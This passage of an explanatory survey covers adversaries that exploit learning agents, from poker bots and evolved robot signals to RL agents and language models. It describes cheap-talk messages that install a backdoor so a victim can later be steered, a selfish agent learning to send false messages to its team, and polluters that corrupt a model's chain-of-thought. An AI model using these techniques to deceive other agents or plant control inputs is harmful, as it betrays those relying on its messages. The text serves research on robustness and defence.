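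The learned adversary won 1,259 mBB/h against a reproduction of Slumbot 2016 built with data files from Slumbot's author. It learned when to bet on its own, and it beat the 522 and 763 mBB/h that local best response, an older method, had won without being told to stay passive early. But local best response won 4,020 mBB/h when the researchers gave it that instruction, so in this case their advice helped more than the training did.

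The learned adversary probably didn't exploit bet translation. Its only options were fold, call, a pot-sized bet and all-in, and Lisý and Bowling note that programs' lists almost always include these. It more likely won by exploiting Slumbot's card groups or other errors in Slumbot's strategy. A learning agent could in principle discover the rounding-point trick, but none of these experiments shows one doing so.

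Timbers and colleagues also tested two AlphaZero-style Go programs that learned to predict the result of a game in different ways. The weaker program won only 23% of its games against the stronger one but was harder to exploit. The adversary beat it about 20% of the time, compared with 40% for the stronger program. When the adversary trained first against a victim that searched only one position per move, and then against versions that searched more, up to the normal 800, its win rate rose to around 90%. An adversary's failure may therefore depend more on how it trained than on the victim.

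### An adversary that removes actions

*When Actions Disappear*, a May 2026 preprint by independent researcher Arahan Kujur, describes a more direct attack on poker agents. The adversary sits between the victim and the game rather than playing, and deletes one of the victim's legal actions before the victim chooses. It always leaves at least one action, and the victim receives no sign that anything is missing.

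In the main experiment, the victim was a deep Q-network, a neural network that predicts the eventual score from each action and usually picks the action with the highest prediction. It first trained by self-play for at least 20,000 hands with every action available. Then the adversary began deleting actions, and the two took turns learning. After every 500 hands of the victim's training, the adversary updated its own network to favor deletions that lowered the victim's score. Kujur compared this adversary with one that deleted actions at random, in Leduc poker and in versions with larger decks. The scores are averages per hand over five runs.

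| Deck | Victim's situations | No removal | Random removal | Learned removal | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 cards | about 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 | 2.2 |
| 10 cards | 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 | 4.6 |
| 20 cards | 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 | 4.7 |
| 40 cards | 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 | 4.8 |

Kujur calculated the ratios, from 2.2 to 4.8, by dividing one final score by the other, without subtracting the small losses that the victim had without any removal. Measuring the drop from that baseline instead gives ratios of about 2.3, 5.8, 6.0 and 5.4. The learned adversary still does several times as much damage in the larger games, but its advantage no longer grows steadily with game size.

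The random adversary may also have affected a different number of situations than the learned one. Kujur controlled for this only in the smallest version of Leduc, using a victim that stores its predictions in a table. When both adversaries deleted actions in the same number of situations, the victim scored −2.32 against the learned adversary and −1.03 against the random one. The learned adversary's advantage was less consistent in Kuhn poker, an even smaller game with three cards. When four of the victim's six situations were affected, the random adversary did more damage than the learned one (−0.41 against −0.28). When all six were affected, the two did nearly equal damage.

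The main adversary also sees the victim's private card, which no poker opponent could. Kujur tested a version restricted to public information, again in the smallest Leduc game. It lowered the victim's score less than the main adversary did, but more than random removal. The victim scored −1.71 against it, compared with −2.30 when the adversary saw the card and −0.98 under random removal.

The adversary learned an easily interpreted strategy in Kuhn poker. When the victim faced a bet while holding the jack, the lowest card, the adversary deleted the option to fold, so the victim had to call and lose. If the victim instead held the king, the highest card, the adversary deleted the option to call, so the victim had to fold a hand that was certain to win.

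Kujur's adversary removes actions from the victim's interface, so the victim loses even if it encodes every card and bet correctly. A bet of 0.74 into a pot of 1, by contrast, is an ordinary legal action that works because the victim's program misreads it. A better translation rule protects a program against the misread bet but not against the deletions, because no policy can choose an action that isn't on offer. More training didn't help Kujur's victims. A normally trained Leduc agent scored −0.58 when the deletions began only after its training had ended. It scored −2.65 after further self-play under the deletions, and an agent trained from scratch under them scored −2.71.

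## Evolved signals that mislead their receivers

Unlike most of the game programs described so far, evolving receivers can adapt to the opponents that exploit them. If receivers lose food or a good mate by following a signal, those that ignore it leave more offspring, and the signal should stop working. Researchers have used small neural networks to study why senders keep misleading receivers despite this, in one case with simulated robots that compete for food and in another with simulated animals that choose mates.

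A sender can mislead a receiver by lying or by exploiting a bias, and neither term implies intent here. A lie depends on a signal whose usual meaning the receiver has correctly learned or inherited. The sender gives the signal when that meaning doesn't hold, or withholds it when it does. A sender exploits a bias when it produces a pattern that the receiver responds to because of how its network happens to combine inputs. The pattern needs no established meaning and may never have occurred while the network was forming.

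A receiver can defend against false signals by tracking how often a signal is true. If acting on a true signal gains one point and acting on a false one loses half a point, following the signal gains points on average as long as more than a third of the signals are true. The receiver has no such record for a pattern it has never encountered, so to defend against that pattern it needs either experience of it or a different network.

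### Robots that learned to follow blue light

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, simulated colonies of ten small robots in a square arena three metres wide. Food lay near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both glowed red, so a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the disc of paper underneath, which was grey for food and black for poison. Each robot could also light up a blue ring that the others could see.

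A neural network with ten inputs and three outputs controlled each robot. Two inputs came from the floor sensors, one for food and one for poison. The other eight gave the average amount of red and of blue in each quarter of the robot's field of view. The network had no hidden layer, so each output was simply

output = tanh( weighted sum of the ten inputs )

Two outputs set the speed and direction of the robot's tracks, and the third turned on the blue light whenever it was above zero. The robot's genome, a string of 240 bits, encoded the 30 weights.

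A robot gained a point for every 50 milliseconds on the food and lost one for every 50 milliseconds on the poison, over ten one-minute trials. Emitting light did not itself lower a robot's score, but attracting other robots did, because only eight could feed at once and they sometimes pushed each other away.

The researchers varied the make-up of the colonies and the method of choosing parents for the next generation. A colony contained either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. The parents were either the 200 best robots out of 1,000, or all the robots from the 20 best colonies out of 100. Each of the four combinations ran 20 times for 500 generations, starting from random genomes. Control runs had the blue lights disabled.

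When clones lived together and the best colonies reproduced, the robots evolved to cooperate. Their blue light had no built-in meaning, so either of two signalling conventions could become established. In 12 of the 20 runs, the robots shone their light near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight they shone it near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Signalling at food worked better, with an average score of 259.6 against 197.0, but no run switched systems in the last 200 generations. A change by senders or receivers alone would have ruined the communication they already had.

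When unrelated robots competed individually, the lights made them worse off than the controls. In all 20 runs the robots tended to light up away from the food, yet in 17 of them they approached blue light. If blue light usually came from somewhere other than the food, the robots should have evolved to ignore or avoid it.

Floreano and colleagues tentatively suggested that the attraction to blue light had evolved earlier, when robots still emitted it at random. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, tested that idea by forcing robots to emit light half the time, regardless of where they were. Once the robots could find the food and stay there, they crowded around it, which concentrated their light there. Blue light was more intense near the food in every generation after the second, and the robots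 were significantly attracted to the light after the ninth. They had correctly learned to associate blue light with food, although no robot was emitting it to signal food.

### How the robots hid the food

Mitri and colleagues then let light emission evolve. Their network had one more input than the 2007 version, and they again selected unrelated robots individually. To measure how much the light revealed, they ranked the four quarters of each robot's view from most to least blue and recorded how often the food lay in each. From these four proportions, p₁ to p₄, they computed

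H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄)

I = (ln 4 − H) / ln 4

The index I is 0 when the light gives no clue to the food's direction and 1 when it gives the direction perfectly. It peaked at about 0.12 in generation 16. That value means the food is in the bluest quarter about 52% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, if it is equally likely to be in each of the other three.

The crowding that made the light informative also put robots that shone at the food at a disadvantage, and the index fell steeply between generations 16 and 46. After generation 52, robots were much less likely to shine near the food than near the poison. They had come to shine less often in general, and the decrease was greatest at the food, so the lights at the poison seem more like a remnant of earlier behavior than a way to lure competitors.

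The robots never hid the food completely. On a scale from −1 (always repelled) to 1 (always attracted), their average response to blue was still 0.06 between generations 36 and 500, compared with 0.2 when emission was random. Mitri and colleagues explain that selection against shining at the food weakened. As the light became less informative, robots followed it less, so a robot that shone at the food attracted fewer competitors. The evidence for this link is modest. The correlation between the robots' attraction to blue and the selection pressure against shining at the food averaged 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 runs.

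Weak selection also allowed the robots' behavior to vary. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never emitted light at the food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. About a third of the robots avoided blue light.

Robots could still benefit from following the light because it was concentrated at the food. Suppose eight robots sit at the food and shine 12% of the time, roughly the evolved rate, while the other two wander and shine half the time. On average, there is about one blue light at the food and one elsewhere. But the paper disc at the food covers only 2.4% of the arena, so it has about 39 times as much blue light per unit of area as the rest. In a further experiment, the researchers cut the mutation rate a hundredfold from generation 250 onwards. The robots shone at the food a third less often, but the light remained just as informative because more of them were feeding.

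By the distinction above, the robots lied, mostly by omission. The receivers had learned a real connection between blue light and food, and the senders weakened it. The receivers' encoding played a smaller part. A network without a hidden layer adds the effects of blue and red light, so it can't learn to approach blue only where it also sees red. A more complex network might have ignored blue lights in empty parts of the arena, but not those at the poison, which also glowed red.

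### Preferences for patterns that a network never met

The second line of work began with a puzzle about animal display. Darwin argued that peacocks have extravagant tails because peahens prefer them, but he did not explain the preference. Enquist and Arak (1993), in *Selection of exaggerated male traits by female aesthetic senses*, proposed that any mechanism for recognising signals has biases, and that males evolve displays that exploit them. Biologists call this *sensory exploitation*. For example, Endler and Basolo (1998), in a review of theories about such biases, report that the calls of male túngara frogs have evolved a pitch that stimulates the females' hearing as strongly as possible.

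*Neural Network Models in Evolutionary Ecology* (Kamo, 2000) describes Enquist and Arak's model and a later attempt to reproduce it. The model represented a female as a network with a 6×6 grid of receptor cells, ten hidden cells and one output, which gave the strength of her response. Enquist and Arak trained the network to accept a simple image of a long-tailed male and reject one of a short-tailed male, which stood for another species. They then showed it new images. It responded to several that resembled the long-tailed male, and some images with even longer tails produced a stronger response than the one used in training.

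A smaller network shows how this can happen. Suppose that a tail appears on a column of six cells and the response is a weighted sum of the cells it covers. The correct male's tail covers the first four cells, and the wrong male's covers the first two. Training might produce the following weights:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Weight | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
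| Response to a tail ending here | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

The network separates the two males perfectly, with responses of 0 and 2. It also responds to a tail of three cells, which it has never seen. This is *generalisation*, which animals need in order to recognise anything more than once. But neither training image covers cells five and six, so the images don't determine the weights for those cells. Here the fifth weight happens to be positive, and a tail of five cells gets a response of 2.3. Biologists call a stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural one *supernormal*.

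If males vary in tail length and females choose the male with the highest response, tails in this example will evolve to five cells and stop. A male with a longer tail is exploiting a bias rather than lying, because a five-cell tail has never meant anything to the female. If the fifth weight had been negative, the same training task would have produced no such bias, so a sender's success can depend on the particular network.

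Enquist and Arak's 1994 model let the signals and the network evolve together. Bullock and Cliff (1996), in *Modelling Biases and Biasing Models*, describe it in detail. The artificial eye was a 7×7 grid of cells, each with a red, a green and a blue receptor, which gave 147 inputs. These fed 15 hidden neurons and a final one that answered yes or no. The signal was a pattern of 5×5 coloured squares, and the network had to recognise it in nine positions and four orientations, or 36 views in all, while rejecting other patterns. A single score measured success:

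score = average response to the signal − average response to the other patterns

Bullock and Cliff's version of the procedure started with a random network and a random signal, and then repeated two steps:

1. It produced a series of slightly altered networks, testing each on the current signal and keeping it if it scored higher than the best so far.
2. It did the same with altered signals, testing each on the current network.

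Enquist and Arak used 100 alterations per step and repeated the cycle 500 times. The network came to recognise the signal almost perfectly, and the signal acquired bright colours and marked symmetry. Enquist and Arak concluded that symmetrical displays might evolve simply because animals have to recognise things from different angles.

In the 1994 model, the network and the signal shared one score, so a change that helped one also helped the other. The model therefore shows a receiver's bias shaping a signal, but the signal does not harm the receiver.

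Some natural cases fall between a lie and an exploited bias. Endler and Basolo describe fiddler crabs, which hide behind upright objects when they cross open ground. Some males build mud pillars beside their burrows, and the pillars appear to draw in passing females. Endler and Basolo call this a *sensory trap*. It is arguably closer to a lie, since the female's response to upright objects is normally useful to her.

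### Do such simple networks exaggerate the effect?

The zoologists Marian Stamp Dawkins and Tim Guilford objected in 1995 that these networks were too simple to justify general claims about animals. The networks' responses to exaggerated signals might not closely resemble real animals' supernormal responses, and their preference for symmetry might be an artefact of the set-up. Networks with only a few units do not necessarily process rotated patterns as a real visual system does.

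Bullock and Cliff's signals also became symmetrical in 20 runs under the original conditions. But natural objects can turn through any angle. When they used 16 orientations instead of four, the signals became much more uniform, tending towards a single bright colour. Signals that began with mirror symmetry also lost their structure. The network favoured patterns that looked the same in every view, and a plain square comes closer to that than an elaborate one.

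Other results also depended on details of the program. If a mutation pushed a colour value outside the range of 0 to 1, the value was set to the nearest limit. Values therefore tended to collect at the extremes, which probably helps explain the bright colours. The original model also used the average effect of random noise in the network. When Bullock and Cliff drew new noise each time instead, the signals ended up only slightly more symmetrical than random ones. They concluded that signals evolved in a simulation of sensory exploitation can also exploit the designer's simplifications.

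In 1998, Kamo and two colleagues published a repeat of the 1993 test, using the same architecture and training images but their own evolutionary training. Their network generalised to similar images but responded most strongly to the male it had trained on, and they found no supernormal response. Training went less well when the random images the network had to reject changed every generation than when the same 20 were used throughout. In the small example above, such images matter because some of them cover the fifth cell, and rejecting them lowers that cell's weight.

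In his thesis, Kamo calls the 1993 result "completely wrong", which seems too strong if applied to hidden preferences in general. In another chapter, he compared networks that inherited their weights with networks that learned from scratch in a single lifetime. Signals became more exaggerated when receivers had to learn individually. Longer and broader training evidently removes some biases, but an animal that learns from few examples may never get that training.

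Endler and Basolo reply to Dawkins and Guilford that the models are meant to capture something common to all sensory systems, not to imitate any particular animal. Even the simplest networks can prefer traits they never evolved to recognise, and networks that evolved to recognise the same target can have different hidden preferences. Endler and Basolo argue that a more complicated network should have more unexpected biases, because its inputs can vary in more ways. This is plausible, but it doesn't support the claim about symmetry or show that the biases are large enough to matter.

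Later work gives mixed support. *A Test of the Critical Assumption of the Sensory Bias Model* (Fuller, 2009) used networks to test whether selection on food preferences also changes mating preferences. Mating preferences did change, but the changes were small and inconsistent, and the two kinds of preference still evolved in different directions. *Vestigial preference functions in neural networks and túngara frogs* (Phelps, Ryan and Rand, 2001) combined network models with behavioural experiments on female frogs, which better answers the criticism that the models have little to do with animals.

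### When honest signals survive

If receivers have exploitable biases, it is not obvious why they keep responding to signals. Krakauer and Johnstone (1995) addressed this question in *The evolution of exploitation and honesty in animal communication*, using evolving neural networks in which senders and receivers had conflicting interests. A University of Maryland lecture slide, *Neural network model*, outlines a simulation of this kind. In it, senders differ in quality, and the receivers that find the best senders leave the most offspring. A poor sender therefore gains by looking like a good one, which harms the receiver.

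Krakauer and Johnstone found that honesty and exploitation can coexist when signals are costly. The cost keeps some honest information in the signals, so receivers benefit from attending to them, but senders can still gain for a while by exploiting a bias in the receivers. Selection soon removes a bias once senders exploit it, but selection and random changes in the receivers' networks keep producing new ones, so each correction protects receivers only temporarily.

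When signalling did not reduce the sender's fitness, selection could not keep signals honest, and receivers quickly evolved to ignore them. The receivers' hidden preferences also weakened, which left senders with less to exploit. Exploitation therefore depended on honesty, because receivers had no reason to respond to signals that never carried useful information.

Emitting light also carried no penalty for the robots, yet they never learned to ignore it entirely, probably because robots that shone while feeding inadvertently revealed where the food was. Even rare flashes added up when most of the robots were feeding in one place. Following blue light therefore kept a small advantage after hundreds of generations of selection for hiding the food.

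## Learned messages that harm the agents who read them

The robots' blue light could only be on or off. Since 2020 researchers have studied networks that write much richer messages, such as lists of numbers or passages of text, directly into another network's input. The writer harms the reader only through these messages, and the amount of harm depends on what the experimenters let it write and on whether the reader is still learning.

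### Messages that the victim could safely ignore

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, gave their adversary almost no power. The victim is an ordinary reinforcement learner that observes the complete state of its task, s. The adversary computes a message of a few numbers from the same state and appends it:

victim's input = ( s, f(s) )

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that do not directly affect anyone's payoff. Here the message does not directly change the rewards or the next state. The victim still sees the state s, so it could ignore the message and lose nothing. The adversary does not see the victim's actions or network. Its rule f always gives the same message in the same state and stays fixed while a victim trains.

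Adversaries in other settings can do much more. In *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026), for example, the adversary replaces the true observation with a similar one, which can hide the true state. Many adversarial policies succeed by producing off-distribution inputs, but the cheap-talk adversary can't do that during training because the victim learns with the adversary's messages present from the start.

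Real systems learn from inputs that outsiders control and that have little to do with the task. Lu and colleagues give the examples of content tags in a recommender system and billboards in the background of driving footage.

### An adversary that trains on whole lifetimes

The adversary is a small network with weights φ. It learns in an outer loop, and each pass contains the complete training of many victims:

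1. The program makes many copies of the adversary and adds a different random disturbance, σε, to the weights of each.
2. For each copy it creates a new victim and trains it from scratch, with that copy's messages in its input.
3. It scores the copy by the victim's average reward over the whole training run. If the aim is to harm the victim, it reverses the sign.
4. It shifts φ towards the disturbances that scored well, in proportion to the average of score × ε / σ.

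This method, called *evolution strategies*, needs only the final scores, so it works without tracing how one message affected thousands of later changes to the victim's network. But it needs many victims. For Cartpole, a task where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the researchers trained about 8.4 million in two hours on four graphics processors.

The other tasks were Pendulum, where the agent swings up a pendulum and holds it upright; Reacher, where a jointed arm moves to a target; and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. The messages were shorter than the state, with two numbers compared with four in Cartpole and 32 compared with 400 in Breakout. The researchers tested each trained adversary on ten new victims and compared the results with those of victims that received only zeros or the output of an untrained network.

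Victims that received the harmful messages scored far below both control groups. When the researchers reversed the adversary's objective, its messages helped victims learn faster. In Cartpole, they helped more than the outputs of a policy that had already learned the task. Even the untrained network's messages improved learning in Pendulum, so an arbitrary function of the state can sometimes be a useful input.

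### Why a lookup table is immune

Lu and colleagues prove that the harm must come from the way a network generalises. Their first proposition concerns a *tabular* victim, which stores a separate policy for every combination of state and message. If the policy for each state is the same for every message before training, the adversary's choice of f does not affect how the victim acts or its average score at any point in training. This holds for every learning algorithm that updates each entry separately.

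The proof compares two copies of the victim that receive messages from different adversaries. In a given state s, one copy always looks up the entry for (s, f(s)) and the other the entry for (s, g(s)). These entries start out equal. Since the messages don't affect rewards or later states, both copies have the same experiences with the same probabilities and make the same updates. The entries therefore stay equal after every step, and neither copy ever uses the rest of its table.

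The result depends on the message rule staying fixed. If the adversary switched to another rule after training, a tabular victim would look up entries it had never updated and act as it did before training.

A network uses the same weights for every input, so a lesson from one state changes its behaviour in others. Suppose a victim must learn to go left in state A and right in state B. It has a single unit, which computes a weighted sum of three inputs and goes right if the sum is positive. The first two inputs are (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B, and the third is the message. A lesson in A lowers each weight in proportion to that weight's input, so with a learning rate of η,

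change in the output at B = −η · ( input at A · input at B )

where the product in brackets multiplies the inputs pairwise and adds up the results.

| Message in A | Message in B | Change at A | Change at B |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | −η | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −10η | −9η |
| 3 | −3 | −10η | +9η |

When the messages are zero, learning to go left in state A doesn't affect what the victim does in state B. When both states get the message 3, learning to go left in A pushes the victim almost as strongly towards going left in B, where it is wrong. When the two states get opposite messages, learning to go left in A helps the victim by also teaching it to go right in B.

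Because the victims rescale their inputs, the real adversary can't rely on sending large numbers and has to choose which states get similar messages. Lu and colleagues found signs of this kind of interference in Cartpole. They divided each victim's experience into ten bins, from early to late in an attempt, and compared the weight changes that each bin called for. The changes from early and late bins conflicted under the harmful messages but agreed under the helpful ones.

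Their second proposition covers victims whose learning algorithm is guaranteed to find an optimal policy in any task of this kind. Such a victim still finds one when messages are present and earns as much as it would without them, but it may take far longer. The unit in the example would also learn both lessons eventually, as the weight on the message moves back and forth while the weights on the two states drift apart. The victims in the experiments had limited training, and the algorithm that trained them has no such guarantee.

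Switching to tables would be an impractical defence. Even if each of the 400 numbers in Breakout could only be 0 or 1, a table would need about 10¹²⁰ entries.

### Steering a victim after training

In another experiment, the adversary had its own goal. In Reacher, for instance, the victim learned to move the arm to a blue circle, while the adversary's goal was to get the arm to a random point. The researchers evolved two message networks together. One sent messages to the victim during training, and the other sent them after training, when the victim's policy was fixed. The second network also received the adversary's goal as input.

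The pair steered victims almost as well as an agent that controlled the arm, cart or pendulum directly. The second network did this the first time it interacted with each victim, without access to the victim's weights. The training messages made this possible. The researchers trained ten Pendulum victims with them, then varied the message while holding the state fixed. The victims' actions changed over a wide range, and all ten responded in nearly the same way. The actions of victims trained with messages from a random network changed over a narrower range.

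The training messages had in effect installed a control input, or *backdoor*, in the victim. In Reacher, an adversary couldn't fully steer a victim that had trained with random messages, even when it could practise against the finished victim. The adversary therefore created the fault by shaping the victim's learned representation and then exploited it, rather than finding a fault already present in the network.

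Lu and colleagues argue that tasks often already contain inputs an adversary could use, so the attack can work even if the designer doesn't let a stranger add numbers to an agent's input. Cartpole can be solved with two of its four state variables, and changing the other two did about as much damage as appending a message. A more serious limitation than access to the input is that the adversary must train a huge number of victims beforehand. This takes little compute for Cartpole but would take a great deal for a large system, unless an adversary developed on small victims also worked on bigger ones.

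### A selfish agent in a cooperative team

The victims in Cartpole had no use for the messages. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied teams that do need to communicate. Each agent sees only its surroundings in a grid world, encodes them as a list of numbers and passes the list to agents within range. A *graph neural network*, which treats the agents as points and the links between them as lines, combines the messages:

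combined messages = S⁰XH₀ + S¹XH₁ + … + SᴷXHₖ

Each row of X is one agent's message, S marks which agents can reach each other, and powers of S carry messages over several links. The matrices H contain learned weights and are indexed by k, which goes up to K, the largest number of links. Each agent chooses its move from its own row of the result. The code that the messages use forms during training, without anyone designing it.

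There were three tasks:

- In the coverage task, six agents explored a 24×24 grid with random obstacles. An agent scored a point for each cell that it was the first to enter.
- The split version divided the grid into halves connected by one gap. The agents started on the left, and only cells on the right scored points.
- In path planning, sixteen agents moved through a 12×12 warehouse to separate goals without colliding. An agent scored a point for every time step that it spent at its goal, up to 50.

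The researchers first trained the whole team to maximise its total score. They then replaced one agent with a selfish one and trained it while the rest of the team stayed frozen. The selfish agent was rewarded only for its own score, with no reward for lying or harming anyone. Its training made its own successful moves more probable, as ordinary training would, but also traced how its messages changed the probabilities of its teammates' moves, and adjusted the messages to encourage moves that raised its score. Tracing this effect requires access to the teammates' networks during training, which the cheap-talk adversary doesn't need.

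The table gives average scores per agent, with the team's score first and the selfish agent's second.

| Task | Fully cooperative team | Selfish agent can't send | Selfish agent can send | After the team retrained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Coverage | 67.1 | 58.6 / 45.5 | 45.6 / 103.7 | 60.8 / 32.9 |
| Split coverage | 52.9 | 47.5 / 27.6 | 34.8 / 90.9 | 50.8 / 10.4 |
| Path planning | 29.1 | 28.0 / 17.8 | 8.9 / 37.7 | 27.1 / 5.6 |

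The ability to send messages raised the selfish agent's score by 128%, 229% and 112%, and lowered its teammates' average score by 22%, 27% and 68%. The selfish agent's results varied a lot in path planning, where its score had a standard deviation of 19.8 when it couldn't send messages.

In the coverage tasks, the messages mostly moved points from the team to the selfish agent. In the split version, the six agents together scored about 265 whether or not the selfish agent could send messages. In path planning, the messages caused a much larger net loss. The fifteen teammates lost about 287 points in total, while the selfish agent gained only 20.

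To find out what the messages meant, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another network on the cooperative agents' messages to reconstruct each sender's surroundings. It did this fairly well. From the selfish agent's messages, however, it produced false maps of the cells that the agent had covered, or a false goal. The selfish agent might only have been using a different code, but a similar test on the teammates' combined messages showed that their picture of the covered area had also become wrong. This is a lie in the sense used for the robots, since the selfish agent exploited a code that normally carried true information.

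The selfish agent learned to mislead only when it competed with the other agents. In a control experiment, the researchers put it alone in one half of a divided grid, still connected to the others by messages. It covered its own half, and whether it could send messages made no difference to any agent's score.

When the team resumed training with the selfish agent present, it recovered most of its losses, and the selfish agent did worse than when it couldn't send messages. Blumenkamp and Prorok conclude that the team can neutralise the manipulation by adapting, but they leave training both sides together to future work. Retraining may therefore have protected the team only from the kinds of false messages it had already encountered.

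Later research has looked for defences that don't require retraining. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) describes one that combines decisions based on several random subsets of the messages, and another that detects abnormal messages and reconstructs the originals. Attacks have also improved. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) proposes ways for an attacker with full knowledge of the system to choose which messages to alter, which agent to target and when. This attacker is outside the team and intercepts messages between its agents.

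### A language model that corrupts its own reasoning

A language model that reasons step by step reads its own earlier steps as input for the next one. If somebody changes a step, the model has no separate record of the original. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) tests this weakness by cutting off a model's correct solution partway, inserting the beginning of the model's reasoning about a different question, and checking whether the model still reaches the right answer.

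Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, turned a similar test into a game called GASP. One language model plays both sides with the same weights but different instructions. The *polluter* corrupts a solution, and the *agent* tries to finish it correctly. A round goes as follows:

1. The agent solves a mathematics problem that the original model had answered correctly four times out of four.
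2. The program cuts the solution at the start or after 25%, 50% or 75% of its length, and removes the next tenth or so.
3. The polluter rewrites the missing part in the same style but makes at least one mathematical statement false, for example by changing "10 − 1 = 9" to "10 − 1 = 8". It may not state a final answer.
4. The agent continues from the question, the correct beginning and the corrupted part. Nothing in its instructions warns it about errors.

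The agent scores 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, while the polluter scores 1 minus the agent's score. Training alternates between five updates for the agent and five for the polluter. The two roles share weights, so training one probably also affects the other.

The learning algorithm compares 64 attempts at the same corrupted solution and makes those that beat the group's average more probable. If all 64 fail, it learns nothing. When the agent recovers with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

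1 − (1 − p)⁶⁴

This is only 6% if p is 0.1%. Li and colleagues therefore added *repair guidance*. The model receives the original and corrupted passages side by side and writes a short correction. Training then makes that correction more probable when the model receives only the corrupted version.

The test used four models with between 1.5 and 8 billion weights and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. GPT-5, a much stronger model from OpenAI, wrote the corruptions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after corruption. Each of the middle columns shows the results with one part of the method changed.

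| Model | Untrained | No repair guidance | Polluter doesn't learn | GPT-5 writes repairs | GPT-5 is the polluter | Full method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 9.8 | 26.3 | 30.8 | 35.5 | 74.2 | 78.5 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 10.2 | 19.6 | 23.1 | 26.5 | 75.0 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.9 | 28.5 | 33.2 | 38.5 | 78.0 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.2 | 34.4 | 40.2 | 46.4 | 83.0 | 85.7 |

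A polluter that learned added 46 to 57 percentage points compared with one that didn't. Using GPT-5 as the polluter worked nearly as well, even though it didn't learn from the agent's failures. The agent evidently needs effective corruptions to practise on, but they don't have to come from an opponent that adapts to it. The source of the repairs mattered more. GPT-5's repairs were less useful than the smaller model's own, probably because they used wording that the smaller model would rarely produce.

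Training also improved accuracy on uncorrupted problems, from 58.7% to 70.3% for the weakest model and from 84.9% to 93.7% for the strongest. The highest scores after corruption came from problems that the model could already solve reliably, where success rose from 12–15% to 96–99%. The choice of problems also makes a big difference on a related test, where the model has to find and explain the first mistake in someone else's solution. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B improved from 12.1% to 87.4% on the selected problems but only from 4.5% to 43.7% on the full set.

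The starting scores are also puzzling. If a model recovered 12% of the time on every problem, a group of 64 attempts would almost always contain a success. Successes must therefore be scarce only on certain problems, or the corruptions must be harder during training.

### How fragile are models without this training?

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, got very different results. They took correct solutions from nine open models and altered them in seven ways, such as adding a false fact, inserting random characters or rewording the text. They made the changes at five points and sampled eight continuations each time. A model counted as recovering if at least five of the eight continuations were correct, and in most cases the models recovered almost perfectly. One of the nine, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, recovered only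 about a tenth of the time in the GASP tests.

The studies used different corruptions and problems, and how much text the models could write may also have mattered. Von Recum and colleagues found that some alterations made the reasoning more than three times as long, because the model stopped to check itself. Li and colleagues limited continuations to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) during training. A similar limit during testing would have cut off some recoveries, which would then have counted as failures.

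*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) supports the more pessimistic view. Models could accurately identify unhelpful thoughts when asked, but had trouble recovering when the same thoughts appeared in their own reasoning. The paper also found that larger models were more easily distracted by short irrelevant thoughts, whereas von Recum and colleagues found larger models more robust.

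Rewording is the most interesting case for encoding because it changes only the form of a text and keeps its meaning. In von Recum and colleagues' tests, rewording removed phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" and lowered accuracy. The models' ability to catch mistakes thus depended partly on the style of the preceding text. An adversary might be able to weaken a model's reasoning without writing anything false.

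### Games between a writer and a critic

Other work trains a reader to judge a text instead of continuing it. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. One copy, the "sneaky generator", changes a correct step in a solution into a wrong one, and the other, the critic, has to spot the error. The winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser gets −1.

The generator could win easily by making a harmless change, which the critic would rightly accept. To prevent this, another model tries to finish the solution from both the original step and the altered one. The change counts as an error only if that model succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. During training, the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in reasoning, rose from 70.8% to 77.7%.

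The generator started out weaker than the critic, and the gap widened when both trained at the same pace. An adversary that rarely wins reveals few of the critic's weaknesses, so the critic can win most of its games without becoming hard to fool. The researchers got better results by matching the improved generator with the original critic and training the next critic on those games. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) applies a similar scheme to made-up claims, with a generator and a detector that take turns learning.

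### When learning protects the reader

The main experiments differ in what the adversary could write and in whether the victim was learning at the time.

| Experiment | What the adversary may write | Is the victim learning? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk during training | A few numbers fixed by the state | Yes | Learns poorly |
| Cheap talk after training | The same, with a new rule | No | Follows the adversary's goal |
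| Team with a selfish agent | Any message in the team's format | No | Loses 22–68% of its score |
| The same team, retrained | The same | Yes | Recovers most of its losses |
| GASP | A false passage in a correct solution | Yes, in turns | Learns to recover |

The team and the language model both overcame the attacks by learning, but the harmful cheap talk exploited the victim's learning. It could do this because Lu and colleagues scored their adversary on a victim's entire training run, so it learned which messages would still cause trouble after many updates. They also tried an adversary that learned alongside the victim and responded only to its current behaviour. Although that adversary had more freedom, since it could change its messages during training and choose them partly at random, the victim learned to ignore it.

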